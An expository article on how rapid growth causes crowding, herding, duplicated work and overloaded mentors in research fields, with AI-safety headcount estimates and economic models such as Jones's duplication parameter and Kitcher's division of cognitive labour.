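# Crowding, herding and duplicated work as costs of rapid growth in research fields

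## What does it cost a research field to grow quickly?

A diseconomy of growth, in research, is a problem that worsens as a field gets larger or grows faster, and that reduces how much each added researcher contributes. Scientists who enter a young field may choose the same few topics, repeat one another's projects without knowing it, and wait for the same reviewers, mentors and machines. The field usually still produces more than before, but not in proportion to the number of researchers added.

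### Why growth helps at first

Most young fields are too small. Ten people who take up a new question have to write the software, collect the data, argue over the definitions and teach the students while trying to answer the question. Much of that work needs doing only once. If one group writes a good software library, hundreds of later researchers can use it without making it less useful to the first ten.

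Size also allows specialisation. A field of three hundred can have someone work full time on statistics, which a field of ten can hardly do, and the specialist soon does it better than the generalists did. Collaborators also become easier to find, because *n* people can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten researchers make 45 possible partnerships and twenty make 190. For a while, then, a field can have increasing returns, meaning that each added researcher raises its output by more than the one before.

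As a field grows, the number of possible pairs of researchers grows faster than the number of researchers. Any two of them might be running the same experiment without knowing it, or want the same instrument on the same night. In a field of ten, everyone knows what the others are doing, but nobody can keep track of everyone's work in a field of a thousand.

Part of the decline in what newcomers add occurs because sensible researchers take the most promising problems first, leaving harder or less important ones for those who arrive later. Better coordination could not recover that loss, though it might recover part of the losses caused by researchers getting in each other's way.

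### Total, average and marginal output

Total output is everything a field produces in a year. Average output is the total divided by the number of researchers, and marginal output is how much one more researcher adds to the total. The table tracks an invented field where we can measure output by counting useful results.

| Researchers | Total output (results a year) | Average output | Marginal output (per researcher added since the row above) |
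|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | – |
| 20 | 26 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 60 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 80 | 112 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 160 | 176 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Total output rises in every row, so growth never does the field net harm. The field has increasing returns up to 40 researchers. After that, each newcomer adds less. In the last step, 80 more people add 64 results, or 0.8 each, while the average is 1.1. A funder who judged the next grant by the average would overestimate what it will produce by more than a third. Economists who model research often represent these diminishing returns with a single exponent, the duplication parameter λ. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output.

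Marginal output is the change in the whole field's output when a newcomer joins, so the 0.8 doesn't measure the newcomers' own ability. Each of them may publish as much as any veteran. But any output that others lose because of a newcomer is subtracted, such as the work a senior colleague would have done in the afternoons spent on training, and a result adds little if another group would have published it a month later anyway. For the same reasons, a rising count of papers is weak evidence that a field's knowledge is growing faster.

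### How researchers publish and earn credit

AI researchers usually first post a draft of their paper, called a preprint, on a public server, where anyone can read it within days. They also send the paper to a conference or journal, whose organisers ask a few other researchers, mostly unpaid, to judge it before deciding whether to accept it. This process, called peer review, takes months. Later papers that draw on the work cite it in their references, and hiring committees and funders treat the number of citations as a rough sign of influence.

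Fast-growing fields rely heavily on preprints. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 benchmarks (standard tests) for AI safety, found that 36% of them circulate only as preprints. One of these, AdvBench, is a set of harmful requests for checking whether a chatbot refuses them, and it has more than 2,600 citations. Many research groups presumably used it instead of writing their own test, and this saving of effort is a benefit of growth. But if the test has a flaw that reviewers would have caught, the flaw affects all those groups' results.

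Credit for a finding goes mainly to whoever publishes it first. Researchers call the contest to publish first a priority race, and they say a team that loses it has been "scooped." The scooped team's paper may be just as careful, but it tends to get less attention. Teams therefore have a reason to keep quiet about unfinished projects, which makes it harder to notice when two of them are doing the same work.

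### Five kinds of loss

Crowding occurs when more researchers work on one topic than is best for the progress of the whole field. Suppose sixty laboratories study a disease, and fifty of them work on the same protein because research on it produced the first good result. Even if all fifty projects are competent and no two are alike, the field would learn more if fifteen of those laboratories moved to proteins that nobody is studying.

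Herding means choosing a topic or method because others chose it, beyond what one's own evidence supports. A doctoral student is herding, for example, if their pilot study favours an old statistical method but they use the fashionable one because last year's prize-winning papers did. The condition about evidence matters because a method's popularity is some sign that it works, so following the crowd can be reasonable.

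Herding often leads to crowding, but either can occur alone. If a hospital releases the only large free dataset on a disease, hundreds of researchers may crowd onto it without herding, because each has sound reasons of their own to use it. Researchers can also herd without crowding, as when a few follow a fashion into an understaffed topic.

Duplicated work is parallel work that yields the same result as another team's and adds little information. For example, two groups might spend a year measuring how fast the same glacier melts, using the same satellite images and method, and publish three weeks apart. Duplication can happen on an uncrowded topic because it takes only two teams, and even fifty teams studying one protein can avoid it if they divide the questions between them. It differs from replication, in which a team repeats a study to learn whether its result holds.

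Rapid growth also puts more work on experienced people. Suppose submissions to a conference double in two years while the number of experienced reviewers grows by a quarter. The organisers can give each reviewer more papers or recruit first-time reviewers, but either way the average paper is likely to get a lower-quality review. Supervisors also have less time for each student. A professor who read every draft when she had three students might read only the abstracts when she has nine.

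Equipment runs short in a similar way. A processor or a night on a telescope is a rival input, meaning that one team cannot use it while another does. Congestion is the delay or loss that users of a rival input impose on one another. In the week before a big deadline, a university's computing cluster fills up, and a job that would have run overnight a month earlier waits four days. Datasets and published theorems do not have this problem, since any number of people can use them at once.

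Overloaded review and mentorship are technically a special case of congestion, since a mentor's time is also a rival input. They are worth considering separately because the remedy differs. Money can usually buy a field more processors, though sometimes after a wait, but it can't buy reviewers with ten years' experience in a subject that is four years old.

### Size or speed?

If a field stopped growing but kept all its researchers, the overload on mentors would mostly ease within a few years as students became supervisors, and peer review would recover too. Both problems therefore depend mainly on how fast the field grows rather than how large it is.

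The faster a field grows, the smaller the share of its people who are experienced enough to mentor others. If it takes five years in a field to become a capable mentor, everyone enters as a beginner and nobody leaves, then in a field growing at a steady rate *g* a year, the share of people with at least five years' experience is 1/(1 + *g*)⁵. That share is 78% at 5% growth, 40% at 20% growth and 19% at 40% growth, which leaves more than four juniors for every senior. The share does not depend on the field's size, so at the same growth rate, mentors would be as scarce in a field of two hundred people as in one of twenty thousand.

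Crowding and duplicated work would continue even if a field stopped growing, because they depend on its size. Crowding depends on how many researchers there are for each worthwhile topic, and duplication on how many pairs of teams might overlap. Rapid growth makes duplication somewhat worse because a larger share of the work is recent and unpublished, and researchers can't avoid repeating a project they haven't heard of. Congestion depends on the field's size relative to the stock of machines, although a sudden rush of users can exceed a supply that takes years to build.

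Herding is harder to attribute to growth, because researchers can all follow one leader even in a field that has not grown for a decade. Fast growth probably encourages it, since newcomers have little evidence of their own and the choices of others are the most visible guide they have.

### How many people work on AI safety?

AI safety research is a convenient place to look for these costs because it is young, small and growing fast. It aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical work includes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, and tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities. Non-technical work covers policy, governance and advocacy. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 at the conferences that *Whose Safety?* (2026) surveyed.

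Nobody knows exactly how many people work on AI safety. The most widely used estimate is 1,100, from a 2025 analysis that the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours cites in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. It includes roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in non-technical work, at just under 120 organisations. The count comes from listing the organisations and guessing how many people at each work on safety full time, based on its team page, LinkedIn presence and published output.

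80,000 Hours suspects that 1,100 is too low because the analysis includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. It can easily miss a computer scientist in an ordinary university department who works full-time on making language models harder to misuse. 80,000 Hours estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, but it gives no method for the figure and adds that not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. Benjamin Todd separately estimates, from his knowledge of the groups involved, that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" work on misalignment (AI systems with goals their makers did not intend). The two estimates agree, but they are hardly independent because Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours.

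Much of the uncertainty comes from the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked four of them how many safety staff they had, and they declined to say. She then had Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to her column, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

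The 2025 analysis included only about 100 people at the first three of those companies, and none at xAI. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions. Glass.ai used a broad one that included security work, efforts to protect users' mental health, and fellows on temporary contracts. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said Glass.ai's figures were too low, and again did not provide their own. Anthropic said that its count of 119 people "materially understates" the true number.

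Replacing the earlier figure of about 100 with 373 would raise the total from 1,100 to just under 1,400. If "a few thousand" is right, most of the uncounted people probably work elsewhere, in universities and in firms that do not call themselves safety organisations, unless the companies' undisclosed numbers are several times what Glass.ai found.

*ai safety ecosystem research notes* describes a newer count, whose results were still unpublished when the notes were written. The contractor who did the count and wrote the notes spent several weeks in spring 2026 mapping the field for MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, and ran into both overcounting and undercounting. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, so a naive count would include him four times. Contractors, including the writer, tend to be left out. Some organisations turned out to be little more than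 a website set up in a burst of enthusiasm. Others do real work, but only part of it concerns AI. Non-Trivial, an incubator for young researchers, puts perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort into AI risk. As more ordinary institutions take up AI safety, there will be more such partial cases, and any single headcount will mean less.

Growth rates are even less certain. The 2025 analysis fitted a curve to its data and estimated that technical staff grew 21% a year. It assigned each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This overstates early staff numbers and understates growth. The same analyst had earlier estimated that the whole field had about 400 people in 2022, and growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is roughly 40% a year. However, some of that increase comes from organisations that the earlier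 list had missed.

If people need five years in a field before they can supervise others, annual growth of 21% leaves about 39% of the field able to supervise, and annual growth of 40% leaves about 19%. Many people enter AI safety with years of experience in machine learning or government, so the shortage of supervisors may be milder than these figures suggest.

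## How much extra effort is lost to duplication?

Growth economists have a standard equation for how research output depends on the number of researchers. It came out of an attempt to repair the theory of economic growth. Models of the early 1990s implied that growth should speed up as an economy gains researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. Economists now usually write its equation for the production of ideas like this:

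new ideas per year = δ · L^λ · A^φ

*L* is the number of researchers, and *A* is the stock of existing ideas. The constant δ sets the overall pace and depends on the units used to count ideas. The exponent φ describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 0.5, a fourfold increase in the stock of ideas doubles what the same researchers produce, because they can build on more. If φ is −0.5, the same increase halves their output, because earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas. If φ is 0, the stock makes no difference.

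The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, usually lies between 0 and 1. At 1, no effort is lost to duplication. The table shows how quickly the losses grow as λ falls below 1, with the stock of ideas held fixed.

| λ | Output if researchers double | Output if researchers rise tenfold | One more researcher's contribution, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 100% |
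| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 5.6 times | 75% |
| 0.4 | 1.32 times | 2.5 times | 40% |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 1.6 times | 20% |

The last column follows from differentiating the equation with respect to *L*, which shows that marginal output equals λ times average output.

Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, use a version of the equation with research spending in place of headcount. They call the loss from λ below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect, and point out that no single firm has a reason to account for it. Each firm is too small to affect the average return on research, so it expects to earn that average, while society gets only the marginal return. In their account, duplication can be accidental, as when two researchers independently discover the same improvement to inkjet printers, or intentional, as when firms race for a patent that only one can win.

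### Duplication by chance

Accidental duplication can be large even if nobody follows a fashion or joins a race. Suppose a field has 100 equally good projects and each team picks one at random, without knowing what the others picked. Each team misses a given project with probability 0.99, so all *n* teams miss it with probability 0.99^n. The expected number of projects that somebody works on is therefore 100(1 − 0.99^n), which is 39.5 for 50 teams, 63.4 for 100 teams and 86.6 for 200.

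A coordinator could have given each of the 100 teams its own project and covered all 100, so this field loses more than a third of its possible coverage through chance alone. The example overstates the loss in some ways, because real teams hear rumours about each other's work and a second result has some value as a check on the first. But it shows that duplication can happen without bad motives or poor judgement.

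It also shows where a value of λ might come from. Going from 10 teams to 20 multiplies coverage by 1.9, which corresponds to a λ of 0.93. Going from 50 to 100 multiplies it by 1.6 (λ = 0.68), and going from 100 to 200 by only 1.37 (λ = 0.45). So λ isn't a constant here. It falls as teams fill up the available projects, and for small changes in the number of teams it is close to

λ = x / (e^x − 1)

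where *x* is the number of teams per project. By this formula, a λ of 0.75 corresponds to about 55 teams for every 100 projects, and a λ of 0.4 to about 160. If newcomers bring new projects with them, so that *x* stays the same, doubling the teams doubles the coverage and nothing is lost.

Suppose that 10 of the 100 projects are fashionable. Fifty of the 100 teams choose only among those 10, and the other 50 choose among the remaining 90. On average, the teams cover 9.95 of the fashionable projects and 38.5 of the others. The total is about 48.5 projects, compared with 63.4 when every team chose at random from all 100.

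The fashionable group gained 3.6 covered projects from the extra attention, while the rest lost 18.5. At this point, one more team on a fashionable project has about a 0.5% chance of being the only one there, compared with 57% for a team that picks one of the other 90 projects. Moving one team from the first group to the second would add, on average, more than half a project to the field's coverage.

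### What values have economists found?

Economists' estimates of λ vary widely. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) used meta-regression to analyse the published estimates and found an average of around 0.2. If that is right, doubling the resources for research yields about 15% more new knowledge in the short run.

Estimates vary with a study's data and methods. Sequeira and Neves found higher estimates in studies that count research labour and lower ones in studies that cover only rich countries. Estimates were also higher in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique that considers only changes in research effort with an outside cause. This may be because research effort is badly measured, which tends to pull ordinary estimates towards zero. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that some results are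 more likely to be published than others, so the average published estimate may be inaccurate.

The estimate of 0.2 also seems too low to measure duplication alone. In the random-choice example, chance would produce a λ that low only if there were about 265 teams for every 100 worthwhile projects. Fashion and races could explain some of the difference, but λ also reflects anything else that immediately makes extra resources less effective. For example, if a research boom pushes up salaries, spending rises faster than the amount of research done, and an estimate based on spending will be too low even if no two teams overlap.

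Jones and Williams asked whether economies spend too little or too much on research. In their 1999 model, duplication and patent races push firms to do too much research. Other forces push them to do too little, because firms capture only part of the benefit of their inventions and later researchers build on their work for free. When Jones and Williams calibrated the model to economic data, they found that private firms usually invest too little. The exceptions were cases with both extremely strong duplication and a very high real interest rate.

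An earlier paper, Jones and Williams (1997), *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, approached the same question through the social return on research. In its formula, the extra output from a unit of research is proportional to λ, so heavy duplication lowers the return. Most estimates of that return come from regressions that ignore duplication, which biases them upward. But the same regressions also ignore the help that today's ideas give to later researchers, and Jones and Williams showed that the estimates are on balance too low. Using a social return of 30% and a return on ordinary capital of 7%, they calculated that the best level of research spending was more than four times the actual level. The published version, Jones and Williams (1998), gives a more cautious "at least two to four times". There can therefore be a strong case for more research even when λ is well below 1.

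In the best-known study of declining research productivity, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb mostly sidestep λ. They divide the growth rate by the effective number of researchers and call the result research productivity, which amounts to setting λ at 1. Any duplication then shows up as a fall in productivity, which readers may mistake for evidence that ideas have become harder to find.

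### Duplication or harder ideas?

It is hard to get a much better estimate from data on a whole economy. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) reports that the number of researchers in the United States grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017. Over the same period, total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, which economists use as a measure of *A*) grew at a roughly constant rate.

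If progress is steady, the equation requires the gain from extra researchers to cancel the drag from accumulated ideas exactly:

λ × (growth rate of L) = (1 − φ) × (growth rate of A)

The data supply the two growth rates, and therefore the ratio (1 − φ)/λ, but they can't supply λ and φ separately. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that φ would be −0.8 if λ is 1 and researchers' average ability stayed the same. The ratio is then 1.8, and many other pairs give the same ratio:

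| λ | φ that fits the same history |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 |
| 0.75 | −0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 |

The history of American productivity fits the top and bottom rows of this table equally well. In the top row, researchers never duplicate work and each discovery makes the next one much harder, while in the bottom row they duplicate a great deal and past discoveries make new ones easier.

Published estimates of φ reflect this trade-off. Ekerdt and Wu list several strongly negative estimates from studies of long-run growth, including −2.1 from Bloom and his co-authors. But Neves and Sequeira, who also found the average λ of 0.2, concluded in their 2018 meta-regression, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, that φ is high, though below 1. Much of this disagreement could come from what each study assumes about λ.

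To forecast long-run growth, economists need only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), because in the model the long-run growth rate of *A* is that ratio times the population growth rate. A research funder needs λ itself to judge how much lost effort better coordination could recover.

### Less able recruits

Ekerdt and Wu argue that both explanations overlook a change in who does research. Researchers made up 0.6% of the American labour force in 1960 and 1.4% in 2017. If most of the people best suited to research were already doing it, the expansion must have drawn in less able researchers. Output per researcher would then fall even if ideas were as easy to find as ever and nobody duplicated anyone's work.

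Ekerdt and Wu estimated the size of this effect from earnings. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than the average one. The spread of researchers' earnings also widened as the profession grew, as one would expect if it was taking in people of more varied ability. They fitted a model to these patterns and concluded that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. In the paper's July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extend the period to 2021 and put the fall at 52.6%.

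If researchers' average ability halved while their number grew sixfold, total research talent only about tripled. Ideas would then have become harder to find much more slowly than one would infer from the headcount. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that accounting for the change in ability makes the long-run growth rate predicted by standard models 1.85 times as high.

The estimate uses pay as a measure of ability, so the other evidence in the appendix matters. In two American surveys, begun in 1979 and 1997, the later cohort of scientists and engineers scored lower on a military aptitude test than the earlier one, while other workers' scores did not shift in the same way. Patent citations also fell. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s drew about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year, the technology and the number of co-inventors.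 Ekerdt and Wu warn that the patent data can't fully separate ability from experience. Recent inventors could be just as able but look weaker in their first ten years if newcomers now have more to learn before doing good work.

Earnings data help with this problem because a change in who becomes a researcher affects the spread of researchers' pay, while duplication has no obvious effect on it. But earnings data can't separate λ from φ. Even with a perfect estimate of ability, the trade-off in the table above would remain, with different values of φ.

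In principle, timing could separate all three. Suppose the number of researchers doubled overnight and then held steady. Duplication would cut output per researcher at once, and the loss would stay constant as long as the supply of projects kept up. Weaker recruits would also lower output per researcher immediately, but only through the newcomers' own work. Ideas would get harder to find gradually, as discoveries accumulated, and would keep getting harder even with no further hiring. If half the researchers then left, the added duplication would end, but ideas would still be as hard to find. Real research sectors seldom change this abruptly. The numbers of researchers and ideas and the share of people in research mostly rise together for decades, which is why the national statistics are hard to interpret.

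### What does this say about one young field?

The economy-wide estimates make it reasonable to expect that an additional researcher in an established field adds less than the average, but they are much less helpful for working out how much less. In AI safety, a young field, the number of technical staff would double in a little under four years at 21% annual growth, the rate in the 2025 headcount. The next doubling would raise output by 68% if λ is 0.75, but by only 15% if λ is 0.2. The published range includes both values, so a funder can't use it to tell which increase to expect.

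A single value of λ at or below 1 also rules out increasing returns, which is a poor assumption for a field that still lacks basic tools and specialists. In the invented field in the opening table, λ is about 1.4 when the field grows from 10 to 20 researchers, then 1.2, 0.9 and 0.65 over the next three doublings. An average λ for a whole economy mostly describes mature fields, so applying it to a field of twenty people would make growth look wasteful at the stage when it is most useful.

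The national λ could equally be too optimistic for a field that is already crowded. When an economy gains researchers, many of them go into new industries and new sciences, so projects increase along with teams. A single field has less room for newcomers to spread out, and if they all take up the same few questions, its λ could be far below the national one.

The kind of research differs too. Jones and Williams say their 1997 paper is about applied research by profit-seeking firms, not basic science. Firms keep projects secret and race for patents, and both encourage duplication. Academic researchers also race for priority, but their preprints should make duplication somewhat rarer.

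Diluted talent may matter less for a small field. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, nearly all of the fall in ability comes from the expansion of college education, which brought a wider range of people into research as a whole. A field of a thousand people can grow without taking in less able researchers if it attracts good ones from other subjects. It can also attract weak ones, and no one can tell from national earnings figures which has happened.

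For a single field, examining the projects themselves is probably more informative than borrowing a value for the exponent λ. A researcher can list what the teams worked on in a given year, count how many reached the same result independently, and check whether their share rises as the field grows. This count will understate the loss because it misses projects that teams abandoned after a rival published. But unlike λ, it would separate duplicated work from the effects of harder ideas or weaker recruits.

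## Why do researchers converge on the same topics?

In most sciences, researchers choose their own topics based on the evidence, what their colleagues are doing, and what might earn them a grant or a reputation. A field can become badly crowded even if each choice is sensible.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) illustrates this with an invented example from the history of chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence favours the phlogiston theory (that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston) over Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry by 51 to 49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist backs the better-supported theory, the whole profession switches theories because of a two-point shift in the evidence. Anyone who wanted chemistry to reach the truth would rather have some chemists working on each theory.

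In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force was large enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and it later proved right. Kitcher argues that their stubbornness benefited geology, even if it was unreasonable at the time.

### Ten researchers and two methods

Suppose ten researchers can each choose between two methods. The first method succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5^n) if *n* people work on it. One person has a 40% chance, a second raises it to 60% and a third to 70%, but it never reaches 80%. The second method is half as likely to succeed with the same number of people, with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5^n).

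If all ten researchers care only about using the better method, they all choose the first, and the expected number of successes is 0.80. The last few add almost nothing, whereas one person on the second method would have added 0.2.

Kitcher modeled scientists who compete for a prize by assuming that they want credit and that everyone who works on a successful method shares the credit for it equally.

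| Split (first–second method) | Expected successes | Expected credit for each person on the first | Expected credit for each person on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 1.16 | 0.155 | 0.078 |
| 6–4 | 1.16 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| 7–3 | 1.14 | 0.113 | 0.117 |
| 8–2 | 1.10 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 10–0 | 0.80 | 0.080 | – |

When all ten researchers are on the first method, anyone who switches to the second raises their expected credit from 0.08 to 0.2, so people switch until the split is 7–3. A fourth person on the second method would expect only 0.094, less than the 0.113 they expect by staying on the first. Competition for credit therefore gets the field most of the way to the best split, which is 5–5 or 6–4.

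It stops short because researchers receive credit according to the average contribution of everyone using a method, not according to how much they each add. The seventh person to join the first method raises its chance of success by less than 0.01 but expects credit of 0.113, nearly all of which would otherwise go to the other six. The same person would have added 0.025 to the expected number of successes by joining the second method.

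Kitcher derived both splits in general form. If the methods' greatest possible chances of success are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *k* measures how quickly the chances rise as people join, the best number to put on the first method is

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

where *N* is the number of researchers. Self-interested researchers settle near *p*₁*N*/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) instead, provided that the methods respond quickly to extra people. In the example *k* is about 0.69, and the formulas give 5.5 and 6.7.

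In the example, two successes are worth twice as much as one. But if both methods would lead to the same answer, only the chance that at least one works matters. If they succeed or fail independently, that chance is 86.7% with a 6–4 split, 86.6% with a 7–3 split and 79.9% with a 10–0 split, so competition for credit would do the field almost no harm.

### Does the credit system really spread people out?

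Most of the credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended this convention, the priority rule, arguing that it divides resources among research programmes in a way that benefits society. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) summarises the mechanism. Scientists weigh a programme's odds of success against the credit they could expect from it, so they do not all join the most promising one.

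This defence assumes that researchers judge the odds well, because competition for credit can't correct a mistake they all share. Suppose all ten in the example think the second method is half as promising as it is, putting its greatest chance of success at 0.2 instead of 0.4. The prospect of more credit then draws only one of them to the second method, leaving nine on the first, and the true expected number of successes falls to 1.00.

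Strevens's later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), examines how the system fails. He uses "herding" for any case in which a research programme has far more people than is optimal, whatever their reasons for joining. This is closer to what others call crowding. He considers several possible causes, and notes that if scientists are biased towards one kind of programme, competition may reduce the excess without removing it.

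Felipe Romero objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the defence relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. Kitcher's model, for instance, assumes that everyone can recognise whether an answer is correct. Romero argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, because a team that confirms someone else's result gets little credit. A false early result could then attract people to a method for years before anyone checks the result.

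Rubin and Schneider object that individual scientists, not "the scientific community", give credit as they hear about discoveries, and they may not hear about the right person. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. James Sakoda had published a more general model in the previous issue of the same journal, based on dissertation work from twenty years earlier, but few people connect it with his name. In Rubin and Schneider's own model, scientists with better positions in the social network can accumulate credit without being more skilled, and the priority rule can push the division of labour away from the optimum. A little-known researcher who expects work on an obscure topic to go unnoticed has a reason to choose a popular one.

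### When the field grows

In the ten-researcher example, adding people to either method achieves little after the first five or six. With twenty researchers, competition for credit splits them 14–6, and expected successes rise only from 1.14 to 1.19. Even the best split would give only 1.20. The field needs a third method to make good use of the extra ten people.

The result is different for a harder problem, where each extra person makes much less difference (*k* = 0.05). Suppose the two methods' greatest chances are still 0.8 and 0.4. Ten researchers should then all use the first method, because the tenth person there still adds more than the first person would add on the second. Once the field has 15 people, it would gain by moving one of them to the second method. But a self-interested researcher will not move until there are 34, because until then a share of the credit from the first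 method is worth more than all the credit from the second.

Growth from 15 researchers to 33 would therefore make this field steadily more crowded, even if nobody made a mistake and fashions didn't change. The researchers chose their topics correctly when the field was small, and they have no personal reason to choose differently until much later.

A method that needs a critical mass is harder still to start. In Kitcher's second model, a method's chance of success rises slowly as the first researchers join, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 20 are enough to get the most out of either method, and the highest chance of success is 60% for the first method and 30% for the second. When everyone uses the first method, each researcher has a 0.6% chance of the prize. Someone who switched alone would have a 0.2% chance, so nobody switches. But if four people switched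 together, each would have a chance of almost 0.8%.

Kitcher concluded that some local autocracy could help science, because a laboratory director who changes direction brings the graduate students along. He also warned that communities can become too large for self-interest to spread them out. In his formula, though, the number of people a method needs grows in proportion to the field. If that number stays at 20 instead, growth eventually makes it easier to leave the popular method, because each person's share of its prize keeps shrinking. In a field of 280, even someone who left alone would gain slightly.

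Researchers also stay with a method because switching takes work. Suppose that any of the original ten researchers who leaves the first method loses a third of the credit they would expect on the second, because they have to learn new software and build new equipment. If everyone starts on the first method, the field then settles at 8–2. Popular methods tend to have better software, larger datasets and more people who can answer questions, so leaving them or starting elsewhere probably gets harder as they spread. A newcomer has good reason to choose the method with a good tutorial, but if every newcomer does so, nobody writes a tutorial for the alternative.

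### Information cascades

Researchers often learn what others are working on long before they learn why. This can lead a whole field to the wrong method even if everyone reasons perfectly, a process economists call an information cascade.

Suppose researchers choose in turn between two methods, A and B. One is better, but at first each seems equally likely to be the better one. Each researcher runs a private pilot study that points to the better method two times in three, and sees which methods earlier researchers chose but not their pilot results. A researcher whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own pilot.

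In truth A is better, but the first two researchers are unlucky:

1. Ana's pilot points to B. She has no other evidence, so she chooses B.
2. Ben's pilot also points to B, and he chooses B too. Had it pointed to A, it would have cancelled out what he could infer from Ana's choice, and he would have followed his own pilot. Everyone can therefore work out what both pilots found.
3. Chen's pilot points to A. He can infer two pilots in favour of B and has one in favour of A, so he chooses B, correctly judging that it has a two-in-three chance of being better.
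4. Dina sees three people on B. She knows that Chen would have chosen B whatever his pilot found, so his choice tells her nothing. She has the same evidence from others as Chen had, and she also chooses B.

Everyone after Dina is in her position. The hundredth researcher sees 99 colleagues using B, but their choices reflect information from only two pilots. An outsider might easily mistake the choices for 99 independent judgements.

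The first two pilots both point to the better method with probability 4/9, both point to the worse one with probability 1/9, and disagree with probability 4/9. If they disagree, they cancel out and the next two researchers are in the same position as the first two. The first pair to agree starts a cascade, so the field eventually settles on the worse method with probability (1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9), or 20%. If 101 researchers instead published their pilot results and followed the majority, they would choose the worse method less than once in a thousand times.

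Each researcher in a cascade is right to herd, given what they know. A mistaken cascade is also easy to break. If one researcher published a pilot that favoured A, it would cancel half the evidence for B. The next researcher whose own pilot favoured A would then choose A, and others would again learn from one another's choices.

Real research differs from the example because scientists publish their reasons as well as their choices, but the reasons come later. In the months before the papers appear, newcomers can see what a famous laboratory is hiring for, which workshops are full, and what their friends have switched to. Results from failed pilot studies may never be published. In a fast-growing field, many people are always choosing topics before these papers come out.

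Peer review could add to the problem if reviewers defer to the prevailing opinion. The Conversation's *Scientists falter as much as bankers in pursuit of answers* describes a study that compared several models of peer review and found herding in all of them. Herding took longest to develop when reviewers could use their subjective judgement, and one of the researchers recommended that journals encourage this. Because the study used models, it provides little evidence of how often reviewers cause herding in practice.

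### The economics of hot topics

Researchers can overcrowd a topic even when they all know exactly what it is worth. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, begin with two researchers and two problems. One researcher alone solves a problem with probability *p*, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability *q*, which is between *p* and 2*p*. A solution is worth *z*H on the more valuable problem and *z*L on the other.

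Both researchers should work on the valuable problem only if

(q − p) zH ≥ p zL

The left side is what the second researcher adds there, and the right side is what they would produce on the other problem. But if the two have equal chances of winning the reward, they will both choose the valuable problem whenever

½ q zH ≥ p zL

Because *q* is less than 2*p*, half of *q* is more than *q* − *p*, so the second condition is easier to meet. Suppose *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.75, and the problems are worth 15 and 10. Both researchers choose the first problem because each expects about 5.6 from it, compared with 5 from working alone on the second. Together they produce 11.25 on average, but would have produced 12.5 by splitting up.

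In this example, crowding reduces output by 10%. Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that the losses can be far larger over time, for two reasons. When one team solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to move to another, and researchers don't consider this burden on others when they join. Researchers also hurry to solve the best problems now because they can't reserve them for later. A planner would be more patient, since a valuable problem left open will still be worth solving next year. In the extreme case, competition wastes so much of the benefit that all research together is worth no more than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves. Hopenhayn and Squintani's large estimates come from rough calculations within the model, not from measured losses.

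The model fixes the total number of researchers, so it examines only which topics they choose. It also assumes that innovators capture the same share of social value on every topic. In the model, patents cannot prevent crowding, because it occurs when nobody has rights over unsolved problems, and patents give rights only over solutions. A "hot" topic here is one that offers a high return per unit of research effort. An important but very difficult problem might not be hot, and could attract too few researchers.

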